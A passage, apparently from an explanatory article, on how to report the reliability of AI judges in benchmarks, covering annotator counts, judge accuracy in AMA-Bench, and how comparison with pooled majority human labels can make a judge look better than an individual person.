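| Annotators | Three per pair on 400 pairs, kappa 0.78, disputes settled by majority vote |

Fiedler would add whether the results are raw or corrected, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and what the confidence intervals cover. If these numbers look bad, he recommends weakening the claim instead of searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

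*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, comes fairly close to this standard. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and the paper reports the judge's accuracy, 92.67%, with a table counting each kind of right and wrong verdict. But all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the error rates may not hold for the other models in the test. The paper also reports that its judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the answers, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears if the two make the same mistakes.

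The number of annotators matters because combining their labels can make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often seem to match or surpass people when researchers compare them with pooled human labels. Suppose three people each label 90% of pairs correctly and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 82% of pairs. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, so a judge that is also 90% accurate agrees with it on 87.8% of pairs. This higher agreement rate makes the judge look better than a person, although both are equally accurate. The fair comparison is with a fourth person, who would also agree with the majority 87.8% of the time.

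Naming the people who wrote the rule and chose the threshold lets readers see whose needs the verdicts reflect. For example, a developer that wants a high accuracy score has a reason to choose a lenient rule.
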